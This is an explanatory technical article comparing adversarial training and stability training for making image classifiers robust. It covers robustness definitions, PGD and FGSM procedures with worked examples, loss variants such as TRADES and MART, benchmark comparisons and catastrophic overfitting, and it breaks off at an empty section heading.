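# Adversarial training and stability training: how each makes neural networks robust, and when each one works

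## Three kinds of robustness a classifier can have

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "aeroplane". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from large sets of labelled pictures. They are often very accurate on similar new pictures, but a change that a person would hardly notice can change the label. Robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label when its input changes in ways that should not matter.

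Two training methods aim to make a classifier robust. Adversarial training searches for the small change to each training picture that most increases the network's error, and trains the network on the changed picture. Stability training adds random noise to each picture and penalises the network when the noise changes its output. Both methods expose the network to altered copies of its training pictures, but whether one can replace the other depends on the kind of robustness the user needs.

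### The output of a classifier

Let x be a picture, stored as a long list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let y be its true label. The last layer of the network produces one raw score z for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a network with three classes gives "cat" a score of 2, "dog" 1 and "aeroplane" 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The predicted label, written f(x), is the class with the highest probability, here "cat".

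Training also needs a measure of how wrong an output is, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true label. Here the cross-entropy is −ln 0.665, or 0.41, if the picture shows a cat, and 1.41 if it shows a dog. Used this way, cross-entropy is a label loss, meaning that it compares the output with the true label.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two sets of probabilities, p and q, and is zero when they are equal:

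KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

If noise on the cat picture moves the output from the probabilities above to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.06. If the noise swaps the probabilities of "cat" and "dog", it is 0.42. The calculation doesn't use the true label, so KL divergence is suitable for a consistency loss, which compares the output on a perturbed input with the output on the clean one. KL divergence reduces to cross-entropy when p puts all its weight on the true label. A consistency loss uses the clean output as p instead, so it is zero when a network gives exactly the same wrong output for the clean picture and the noisy copy.

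### The size of a perturbation

A perturbation, written δ, is the change added to a picture x, so that the network receives x + δ. Two measures of its size are common. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel value. For a picture with three pixel values and the perturbation (0.03, −0.04, 0), the ℓ2 norm is 0.05 and the ℓ∞ norm is 0.04.

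The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms of a perturbation can differ greatly on real pictures. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, or 3,072 values each. Adding 0.01 to every value gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.55. A perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation size allowed to an attacker, and it is hard to interpret unless the norm is given. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture uniform grey, while an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each value by less than 0.01.

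### Three targets

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) pointed out in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that much of the literature has used "robustness" as a synonym for resistance to deliberate attack. So it is safer to state what a classifier has to withstand.

The strictest target is worst-case robustness. A classifier meets it on a picture x if

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

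A single bad perturbation within the budget counts as failure, however unlikely it is to occur by chance. Engineers can't try every δ, so they search for a bad one, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps within the budget. They then report robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network still labels correctly under that attack. The search may miss bad perturbations that a better attack would find, so the true robust accuracy may be lower than the reported figure.

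Probabilistic robustness is more forgiving. It requires the right label under most random perturbations, with a tolerance ρ for the rest:

P[f(x + δ) = y] ≥ 1 − ρ, with δ drawn from a stated noise distribution

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) builds a training method around this tolerance. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for this kind of robustness, uses the probability itself as the score. Suppose a network labels a picture correctly on 9,950 of 10,000 noisy copies. Its estimated probabilistic robustness is 0.995, which passes with ρ = 0.01 but fails with ρ = 0.001. The noise distribution matters as much as the tolerance. For Gaussian noise, the distribution is set by σ, the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value.

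The third target, corruption robustness, concerns damage that pictures suffer in ordinary use. Here c stands for a process such as JPEG compression or motion blur, and the measure is an average over a list C of such processes:

average over c in C of P[f(c(x)) = y], with (x, y) drawn from the test data

Hendrycks and Dietterich made this concrete with ImageNet-C, a set of damaged copies of pictures from ImageNet, the large benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. It covers 15 types of corruption from four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital processing), each at five levels of severity. The definition requires a judgement about which kinds of damage occur and how badly, rather than a norm and a budget. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) made such a judgement in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* and called it subjective. The strengths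 they thought likely in practice included Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05, JPEG compression at quality 30, rotation by up to 30 degrees and a crop displaced by up to 3 pixels.

A classifier with one kind of robustness may lack the others. Worst-case robustness implies probabilistic robustness if the noise always stays within the budget. But Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 on a CIFAR-10 picture has a typical ℓ2 length of about 2.8, more than five times an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so worst-case robustness within that budget doesn't guarantee robustness to the noise. A displaced crop changes nearly every pixel value near an edge in the scene, so it can also lie far outside any budget set for an attacker.

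All three formulas compare the classifier's prediction with the true label y. Some authors instead compare it with the prediction on the clean picture, f(x + δ) = f(x), a difference that is easy to miss when comparing published figures. Hendrycks and Dietterich use this second form for what they call perturbation robustness. A classifier can score well on it while consistently giving the wrong label.

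### One picture, two verdicts

An experiment on one picture of an aeroplane shows how far the first two targets can diverge. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Their network for aeroplanes and cats labelled 95.2% of test pictures correctly. For each picture, they computed the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moved the picture along it until the label changed. A perturbation that altered no pixel value by more than 0.05 was enough to change the aeroplane's label. Of 2,000 random perturbations about ten times as large in ℓ2 norm, only four (0.2%) changed it.

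On this picture, the network has an estimated probabilistic robustness of 99.8% under strong noise, so it meets the probabilistic target with ρ = 0.01. It fails the worst-case target at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. Which of two pictures ranks as more robust can also depend on the target. A picture of a cat from the same experiment was somewhat harder to attack, needing a change of up to 0.19 in a pixel value, but it was less robust to noise, with 4.15% of the draws changing its label.

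The aeroplane is fairly typical. The attack succeeded on 86% of the test pictures that this network had labelled correctly. Random perturbations five times as long as the attack changed the label at least once in 2,000 draws for only 4.6% of the successfully attacked pictures, and perturbations ten times as long did so for 32%. This is a strict test, since a single changed label counts as a failure. The gap was even wider for two larger networks trained on ImageNet. For one of them, ResNet50, the attack succeeded on 94.2% of pictures, and random perturbations ten times as long changed the label even once for just 2.5% of these.

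Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had drawn the same contrast in terms of distance. They compared how far a picture must move in the worst direction and in a random direction before its label changes, and found that networks with a very short distance in the worst direction can have a long one in a random direction.

### Where the two methods came from

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, traces them to 2004 work on linear spam filters. For deep networks, the work began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that would make a network give a picture a chosen wrong label. They found one for every picture they tried, and named the results adversarial examples. Changes averaging about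 0.0065 per pixel made AlexNet, an early image network, label a range of unrelated pictures "ostrich". One of their networks for handwritten digits made no errors under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, while worst-case perturbations with an average size of 0.065 reduced its accuracy to zero.

The same paper contains a first version of adversarial training, in which fresh adversarial examples were continually mixed into the training set. This brought the test error of a small digit-recognition network below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size trained with a standard penalty on large weights. The gain was in ordinary accuracy, and the method was slow because each adversarial example required its own optimisation.

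*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) removed most of that computation with the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In its best-known demonstration, a step of ε = 0.007 changes the label of one photograph from "panda" to "gibbon", as the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts. On the pixel scale of the attacked network, 0.007 is about the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Because these examples take so little computation, it became practical to train on them throughout. Doing so cut the error rate on handwritten digits under the fast gradient sign attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, though this attack is weak because it takes only a single step. The underlying problem persists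 and is still being studied, for example in the theoretical paper *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

Stability training was developed to handle accidental changes to images that can mislead a classifier. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng et al., 2016) deals with large collections of web images, where the same photograph appears in many versions because people and websites compress, resize and crop it. In one example, a person could not tell two neighbouring video frames of a fox apart, but the network gave "fox" a score of 27% on the first and 63% on the second, so with a threshold of 50% it recognised the fox only in the second. In another, a network that measures image similarity placed a photograph about as far from its own compressed copy as from an unrelated picture.

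Goodfellow co-authored this paper, as he had the 2013 and 2014 papers, and it presents the new method as an extension of adversarial training to naturally occurring perturbations. The researchers used Gaussian noise as a general stand-in for these perturbations and penalised changes in the output. They did not train on compressed or cropped copies, because they expected that robustness to one kind of damage would not carry over to another. The method therefore trains against random noise in the hope of making the classifier robust to corruption, and experiments are needed to test whether it does.

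### Who or what produces the perturbation

Before choosing between the methods, a user needs to know who or what will perturb the classifier's inputs. If a camera added random noise of the strength that Sutton and colleagues used, it would cause an error on their aeroplane image about twice in a thousand shots. An attacker with access to the gradient would cause an error every time, because the attacker chooses the perturbation deliberately.

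This also explains much of the disagreement over how much the worst case matters. Robey and colleagues argue that worst-case training is too conservative, since it lets a few rare perturbations determine the whole solution. Zhang and colleagues add that many applications only need the risk of error to stay below an acceptable level. Sutton and colleagues warn that a classifier can do well under random noise and still have a weakness that tests with random noise will almost never reveal. The argument from rarity is sound when the perturbations come from a sensor, but not when they come from somebody who gains by a wrong label, since that person will look for the rare case.

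If nobody has both a motive and the means to alter the input, the perturbations come from equipment, software and weather, so the relevant kinds are probabilistic and corruption robustness. Speech recognition researchers have long worked on this assumption. They pay more attention to street noise and background chatter than to adversarial audio, Hendrycks and Dietterich note, because such noise is always present and remains an unsolved problem.

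Many systems face more than one source of perturbed inputs. A website that screens uploaded photographs will mostly receive pictures compressed by a phone or app, along with a few from people trying to get past the filter. Those few would have almost no effect on an average over all uploads. The site therefore needs to measure accuracy on compressed and resized pictures at the strengths its users produce, and separately measure robust accuracy under an attack with a stated norm and budget.

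## How to train on worst-case perturbations

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as a single formula, and most later methods are variations on it:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss, usually cross-entropy. The inner maximisation is an attack on one picture, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked pictures. Mądry and colleagues trace formulas of this kind to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions around 1940.

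If the inner maximum of the cross-entropy is below 0.69, the true label has more than half of the probability under every perturbation in the budget. This guarantees that no attack within the budget can succeed. In practice, the guarantee depends on how close the search gets to the true maximum. To test the search, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures. The searches ended at many different points, often far apart, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The evidence supports this for typical pictures, although it can't exclude an isolated point with a much higher loss.

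### The procedure

For each batch of training pictures, the steps are:

1. Choose a norm and a budget ε. The steps below use the ℓ∞ norm.
2. Start at a random perturbation δ, with each entry drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture at x + δ, and move every entry of δ by a step α in the direction that raises the loss: δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)).
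4. Project back into the budget by cutting any entry of δ above ε to ε and any entry below −ε to −ε. Then clip x + δ so that every pixel value stays between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, usually seven to ten times.
6. Update the weights using the loss at the final x + δ, as if it were an ordinary training picture.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is this search with a single step of size ε from δ = 0. For an ℓ2 budget, step 3 moves δ a distance α along the gradient itself, and step 4 shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer. Each image gets a new random start every time it comes up in training, so Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in using several starts per batch.

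Step 6 holds δ fixed, although changing the weights would also change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies holding it fixed when the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a real network, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily when Mądry and colleagues trained this way. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier tried perturbations that let the training step account for how the perturbation would change with the weights, but these improved the network less than plain FGSM did.

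### Two steps by hand

As an example, suppose a classifier labels pictures with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, as 1 or −1. It computes the score s = 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 1 and predicts the sign of s. Its loss is ln(1 + exp(−ys)), the cross-entropy for two classes, where y is the true label. The picture is (0.6, 0.3) with true label 1, the budget is ε = 0.1, the step size is α = 0.07, and the random start is (0.05, −0.02).

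The gradient with respect to the picture is −y times the weights (4, −3) times the probability of the wrong label. At the random start this probability is 0.32, so the gradient is (−1.27, 0.96). Only the signs matter, so the first value should go down and the second up.

| Stage | δ | Perturbed picture | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | (0, 0) | (0.60, 0.30) | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Random start | (0.05, −0.02) | (0.65, 0.28) | 0.76 | 0.38 |
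| After step 1 | (−0.02, 0.05) | (0.58, 0.35) | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| After step 2 | (−0.09, 0.10) | (0.51, 0.40) | −0.16 | 0.78 |

The second step would have taken δ to (−0.09, 0.12), but the projection cut the second entry back to 0.10. The score is now negative, so the predicted label has changed. A third step would reach the corner of the budget, (−0.10, 0.10), where the score is −0.20 and the loss is highest.

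FGSM reaches that corner in a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that it finds the exact worst case for this type of classifier, because the gradient has the same signs everywhere. The worst perturbation lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. Tiny changes do so much damage to real pictures because this sum covers thousands of weights. With 3,072 pixel values, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and a budget of 8/255, the score can shift by 9.6. In a deep network, the gradient changes direction within the budget, so one step may miss the worst perturbation.

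The next step updates the weights using the final point, where the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 0.54. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weights become 4.14 and −2.89 and the constant term becomes −0.73. The clean picture now scores 0.88, and the worst perturbation can lower that score by only 0.70, so the classifier labels the picture correctly for every perturbation within the budget. Much of the gain in score comes from the increase in the constant term, which also raises the score of every picture with the other label. Real training avoids this by averaging the update over a batch that contains all the classes.

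### What each loss compares

The main methods all use this search, or a similar one, but do different things with the result. In the formulas below, x′ is the perturbed picture, p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities and CE is cross-entropy.

The mixed loss of Goodfellow and colleagues gives equal weight to the clean picture and its FGSM copy:

0.5 · CE(p(x), y) + 0.5 · CE(p(x′), y)

Both terms compare the network's prediction with the correct label. The equal weighting was a first guess that worked well enough, and no other weighting was tried. Error on perturbed validation images turned out to be a better guide to when to stop training than error on clean ones, because the clean error levelled off while the perturbed error was still changing.

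Mądry and colleagues dropped the clean term and used PGD to find x′:

CE(p(x′), y)

Training on worst-case perturbations still covers the clean picture in principle, because δ = 0 is within the budget and so the worst-case loss can't be lower than the clean loss. But this task is much harder to learn. In one set of experiments, small networks trained this way predicted the same class for every picture, although they could learn the ordinary task. Larger networks did not have this problem.

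Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) adds a consistency loss. "Logits" is another name for the raw scores z, and the method penalises the distance between the scores for the clean and perturbed pictures:

α · CE(p(x′), y) + (1 − α) · CE(p(x), y) + (1/λ) · ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖₂

In this formula, α is a weight between 0 and 1, not a step size. Stronger attacks later broke the best-known ALP model, but the loss remains a common baseline. Two results labelled "ALP" may come from different losses. For example, in *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues use squared differences between probabilities and leave out the clean label loss.

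TRADES goes further and removes the true label from the perturbed picture altogether. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived it by splitting the worst-case error into two parts: the ordinary error on clean pictures, and the share of pictures that the network labels correctly but that lie within ε of a different label. They illustrate the tension between these with a line divided into short stretches of length ε whose labels alternate. A classifier that follows the labels makes no ordinary errors, but an attacker can defeat it everywhere. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker. The TRADES loss has one term for each part:

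CE(p(x), y) + β · max over x′ of KL(p(x)‖p(x′))

The number β, which the paper writes as 1/λ, sets the weight of consistency relative to accuracy. The second term is a consistency loss that doesn't use labels, so it can also train the network on unlabelled pictures, but only the first term can correct a wrong prediction on the clean picture.

TRADES also searches differently, maximising the KL divergence rather than the label loss. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, at the clean picture, so the gradient there is zero and a search starting from δ = 0 would never move. TRADES therefore starts from the clean picture plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. The TRADES paper names stability training as a related method that uses Gaussian noise itself as the perturbation instead of searching for the worst one.

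The KL divergence is not symmetric, so anyone who reimplements TRADES has to choose the order of the two outputs. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) point out in a footnote to *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that the TRADES paper puts the perturbed output first, in the place of the label, while the released code puts the clean output first, as above. The TRADES paper says that the two can be exchanged, and both orders are in use. For example, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the perturbed output first. The difference can be large for confident networks. If the clean probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 and the attack changes them to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the divergence is 0.81 with the clean output first and 1.68 with the perturbed output first. A value of β tuned for one order may therefore be too strong or too weak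 for the other.

MART brings the label back to the perturbed picture and keeps the consistency loss, but varies its weight from picture to picture. *PRBench* gives it as

CE(p(x′), y) + λ · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL(p(x)‖p(x′))

where p_y(x) is the probability that the network gives the true label on the clean picture. A picture with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.2 gets 0.8, so training concentrates on pictures that the network already finds hard. The original version of MART also adds a penalty to the first term when the most likely wrong label has a high probability.

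| Method | Label loss on clean picture | Label loss on perturbed picture | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed loss (2014) | Yes | Yes | None |
| PGD training (2017) | No | Yes | None |
| ALP | Yes | Yes | Distance between raw scores |
| TRADES | Yes | No | KL divergence |
| MART | No | Yes | KL divergence, weighted by picture |

In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues compared four of these losses by training the same 18-layer network, ResNet-18, with each on CIFAR-10 and testing it with AutoAttack, a widely used set of strong attacks that needs no tuning. Robust accuracy ranged only from 46.3% for PGD training to 49.0% for TRADES. Clean accuracy varied more, from 74.0% for ALP to 83.8% for PGD training. *PRBench* reports no error bars for these figures, so a difference of about a point between two losses may not mean much.

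They also tested a new combination, KL-PGD, which finds the perturbation as TRADES does but then trains on the label loss alone. It differs from PGD training only in the quantity that the search maximises. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 83.8% to 87.6%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.3% to 44.8%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that searching with the KL divergence is more effective, but they base this on a composite score that also counts clean accuracy, robustness to random noise and training time. Judging by these figures, PGD training is the better choice for a user concerned only with attackers.

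Another recent change to the search, AT-PR (2025), runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of errors. This is meant to remove as many bad perturbations as possible, rather than just the worst one. In the same test, it reached 86.4% clean accuracy and 44.0% under AutoAttack, but each pass through the data took about five times as long as with PGD training.

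### Standard settings for CIFAR-10

The usual settings for TRADES on CIFAR-10 are an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), ten steps of size 0.007 and β = 6. PGD training typically uses the same budget with seven steps of 2/255. Papers use different pixel scales. Mądry and colleagues, for example, write their budget as 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. A budget used on the wrong scale will be either too large to make sense or so small that it has almost no effect.

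The budget ε determines which perturbations the network learns to resist. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their trained networks at different values of ε, accuracy held up as long as ε was no larger than in training. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell sharply when ε was slightly larger than that.

The number of steps and the step size together determine how far the search can travel. Ten steps of 0.007 cover 0.07, slightly more than the full width of the budget from −ε to ε, so the search can reach any corner from any starting point. Seven steps of 2/255 cover 14/255, which is enough to reach the edge from the middle but not to cross from one side to the other. More steps give a stronger attack, so it is wise to test with a longer search than the one used in training. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues labelled 50.0% of test pictures correctly under the seven-step attack it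 was trained on and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack.

The effect of β shows up clearly in a sweep on ResNet-18 by Zhang and colleagues in the TRADES paper, measured with a twenty-step PGD attack:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about four. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only six points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by slightly more than five. On a larger network, raising β from 1 to 6 gave a better trade-off, increasing robust accuracy from 49.1% to 56.6% and lowering clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9%. The right value therefore depends on the network and on how much harm a wrong answer on an ordinary picture would do.

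### How single-step training fails

Each search step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, so training with a single FGSM step is much faster than training with ten steps. But single-step training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network becomes robust to the single-step attack and loses nearly all its robustness to PGD, often within one pass through the data. Robust overfitting is a separate, gradual decline in robust accuracy on test images that also affects training with many steps.

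Mądry and colleagues saw an early form of the problem when networks they trained with FGSM at a large ε had no robustness to PGD. They suggested that FGSM produces such a narrow set of perturbations that the network can just learn them. At a small ε, the loss is close enough to linear within the budget that one step finds nearly the same perturbation as many steps.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained a network with FGSM at a fixed size of 8/255 until it failed, then attacked it with FGSM steps of various sizes. Accuracy remained high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at the weaker 2/255. The network had lowered its loss at the distance where training perturbations always landed, but the loss between the original input and that distance had become strongly curved. A full-size FGSM step then jumps over the region where the network is vulnerable and lands where it is safe.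 Training continues on these harmless examples, which distorts the loss further.

The clearest symptom is higher accuracy under FGSM than on clean pictures. One network trained with plain FGSM on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, scored 36.6% on clean pictures, 88.2% under FGSM and 0.01% under a ten-step PGD attack. Testing it only with FGSM would have made it look highly robust.

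Clean accuracy is not a reliable sign of catastrophic overfitting. Teymourian and colleagues write that catastrophic overfitting does not reduce it, but in their own results on PathMNIST, a collection of small images of tissue samples, the failed FGSM network scored only 36.5% on clean images, compared with 88.2% for ordinary training. It is safer to run a short PGD attack on held-out images regularly during training and keep a copy of the weights from before any collapse.

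They also propose an earlier warning, the cosine similarity between two gradients with respect to the picture. One is the gradient used to create the perturbation, and the other is the gradient at the perturbed picture. This takes almost no extra computation because the weight update nearly computes the second gradient anyway. A value near 1 means that the loss is close to linear, and a sharp drop means that the loss is curving. In one run on CIFAR-10, the value began to fall around batch 3,775, while accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated only around batch 3,825. Those fifty batches give a program enough time to stop training or change the step size, though a person would have little time to react.

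### Which remedies hold up

The simplest remedies change where the single step begins. FGSM-RS first adds uniform random noise within the budget, and N-FGSM draws the noise from a wider range. FGSM-PGI starts from perturbations found earlier in training. Other methods add a penalty to keep the loss from curving. GradAlign penalises differences in gradient direction between neighbouring points, ELLE encourages the loss to be locally linear, and NuAT penalises inconsistent outputs around each image. LIET, from 2025, removes label information during training.

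*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared over twenty such methods. On each dataset, every method used the same network, 100 passes through the data and no extra images, and was run three times. The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack and the standard deviation across runs. The PGD row uses weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
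|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 26.64 ± 0.13 | 19.88 ± 0.09 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 26.29 ± 0.16 | 19.55 ± 0.11 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 14.41 ± 3.29 | 10.20 ± 0.44 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 17.87 ± 0.19 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 18.79 ± 0.08 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 |
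| Plain FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 16.62 ± 0.54 | 14.87 ± 3.77 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 21.21 ± 2.37 | 18.81 ± 0.21 |

LIET and FGSM-PGI come within a point of PGD training on all three datasets and take well under half the time. N-FGSM is a little weaker but dependable and simple to implement. FGSM-RS, the oldest of these remedies, varies widely from run to run. NuAT is nearly level with PGD on CIFAR-10 but falls far behind on the two harder datasets. ELLE's huge spread on CIFAR-10 is consistent with two normal runs and one collapsed run.

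Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10, that is true only against PGD without weight averaging, which scored 44.33%. They say they applied weight averaging to every method, so the fair comparison is PGD with weight averaging, which no single-step method beats on CIFAR-10. LIET's lead on Tiny ImageNet is 0.11 points, less than the variation between runs. Pan and Yao also helped develop LIET, which is a reason to test it independently.

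The benchmark probably understates how often training collapses. For each run, Pan and Yao kept the weights that did best against PGD on validation images, so a network that failed late in training would be scored on its weights from before the failure. That may be why plain FGSM gets 37.28% on CIFAR-10 rather than something close to zero. They also don't state the budget ε, so their figures are hard to compare with those from other papers. PGD alone is not enough for the final test, since one method, SSAT, scored 52.4% on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD but only 38.3% under AutoAttack.

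Methods that work on these datasets can fail on others. On PathMNIST, with a budget of 8/255, Teymourian and colleagues measured accuracy under AutoAttack of 1.0% for FGSM-RS, 1.9% for N-FGSM and 0.8% for GradAlign. ELLE did much better, at 34.6%. But with a wider network, ELLE scored 18.64% on clean images and under every attack, as happens when a network always predicts the same class. TRADES failed in the same way on two of the four convolutional networks they tested. Identical clean and robust accuracy is therefore a warning sign, even for multi-step adversarial training.

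Their own remedy, SORA, adjusts the size of the step to the curvature of the loss. Let r be the slope of the loss at the perturbed picture divided by the slope at the starting point, both measured in the direction of the step. SORA sets the largest allowed step to

0.02 / (1 − r), up to a limit of 2ε

and uses the limit whenever r is 1 or more. If the slope has hardly changed, say r = 0.9, the formula gives 0.2 and the limit of about 0.063 applies. If the slope has fallen to zero, the largest step is 0.02, and if it has reversed to −1, the largest step is 0.01. The method keeps a running average of r from earlier batches, so it needs no extra passes through the network, and it then draws a random step for each pixel value between zero and the maximum.

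On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest possible step nearly all the time, which suggests that the loss there is naturally close to linear and helps explain why simpler remedies work. On PathMNIST, it kept changing the step and reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Most of SORA's robustness seems to come from the adaptive step size. Without it, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random draw for each pixel value lowered it by only 0.2 points.

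Teymourian and colleagues claim that SORA matches or beats the best fast methods in every setting, but their tables contain exceptions. On Tiny ImageNet with a wide network, it scored 14.3% under AutoAttack and N-FGSM scored 16.6%. They also ran the competing methods with fixed settings from earlier papers, which favours a method designed to work without tuning. They report that searching for better settings either did not fix these methods' poor results on PathMNIST or did so only with settings that made results much worse on other datasets.

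Vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, appear less prone to this failure than convolutional networks. One trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 had about 25.4% accuracy under both FGSM and ten-step PGD. But the same kind of network failed on PathMNIST, with 82.4% accuracy under FGSM and 8.2% under PGD.

Another remedy is to take a second step. Two-step PGD did not collapse on PathMNIST with any of the five networks that Teymourian and colleagues tried. On the network where SORA scored 35.5% under AutoAttack, two-step PGD scored 40.8% and ten-step PGD scored 50.7%. For a dataset on which nobody has tested the single-step methods, two steps are a safer starting point than one, and ten are better still if there is enough compute.

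## How to train for stable outputs under Gaussian noise

Stability training replaces the search for a worst case with a random draw. Zheng and colleagues give its loss as

L₀(x) + α · D(f(x), f(x′)), with x′ = x + δ and every entry of δ drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ

Here L₀ is the ordinary loss for the task, D measures the distance between two outputs, and α sets the weight of the stability term. The symbol f(x) stands for the network's whole output, not just the predicted label.

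The choice of D depends on what the network produces. For a classifier, D is a divergence between the two lists of class probabilities. Zheng and colleagues' image-similarity network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of 64 numbers, and gives similar pictures embeddings that are close together. D is then the ℓ2 distance between the two embeddings. Every embedding has length 1, so the network can't lower the stability term by shrinking its embeddings towards zero.

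### One training step

For each batch of training pictures, the steps are:

1. Draw fresh Gaussian noise for every pixel value and add it to a copy of each picture.
2. Run the clean pictures and the noisy copies through the same network.
3. Compute L₀ from the clean outputs only.
4. Compute D between each clean output and its noisy counterpart, multiply it by α, and add it to L₀.
5. Update the weights using the gradient of the total.

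Suppose the network gives "cat", "dog" and "aeroplane" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on a clean picture of a cat, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the noisy copy. L₀ is −ln 0.7, or 0.357. The distance that Zheng and colleagues use for classifiers is 0.887. With α = 0.1, the total loss is 0.445.

Most training programs rescale pixel values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before the network receives them. The noise has to be added before this rescaling, as Laermann and colleagues do. If the original pixel values, on a 0 to 1 scale, have a standard deviation of about 0.25, noise with σ = 0.05 added after the rescaling is equivalent to noise with σ of only about 0.0125 on the original scale.

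Each step processes two copies of every picture, which adds considerable computation and memory use. To save time, Zheng and colleagues first train with L₀ alone, then add the stability term in a final fine-tuning phase that updates only the last, fully connected layers. They report that this performs as well as training the whole network with the stability term from the start. Laermann and colleagues also found that adding the term late works about as well. They trained for 30 passes through the data without it and then 10 with it, but they don't mention freezing any layers. The last layers can only recombine what earlier layers have computed, so if a network is still unstable after fine-tuning only those layers, it makes sense to fine-tune all of it.

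### Why the label loss stays off the noisy copy

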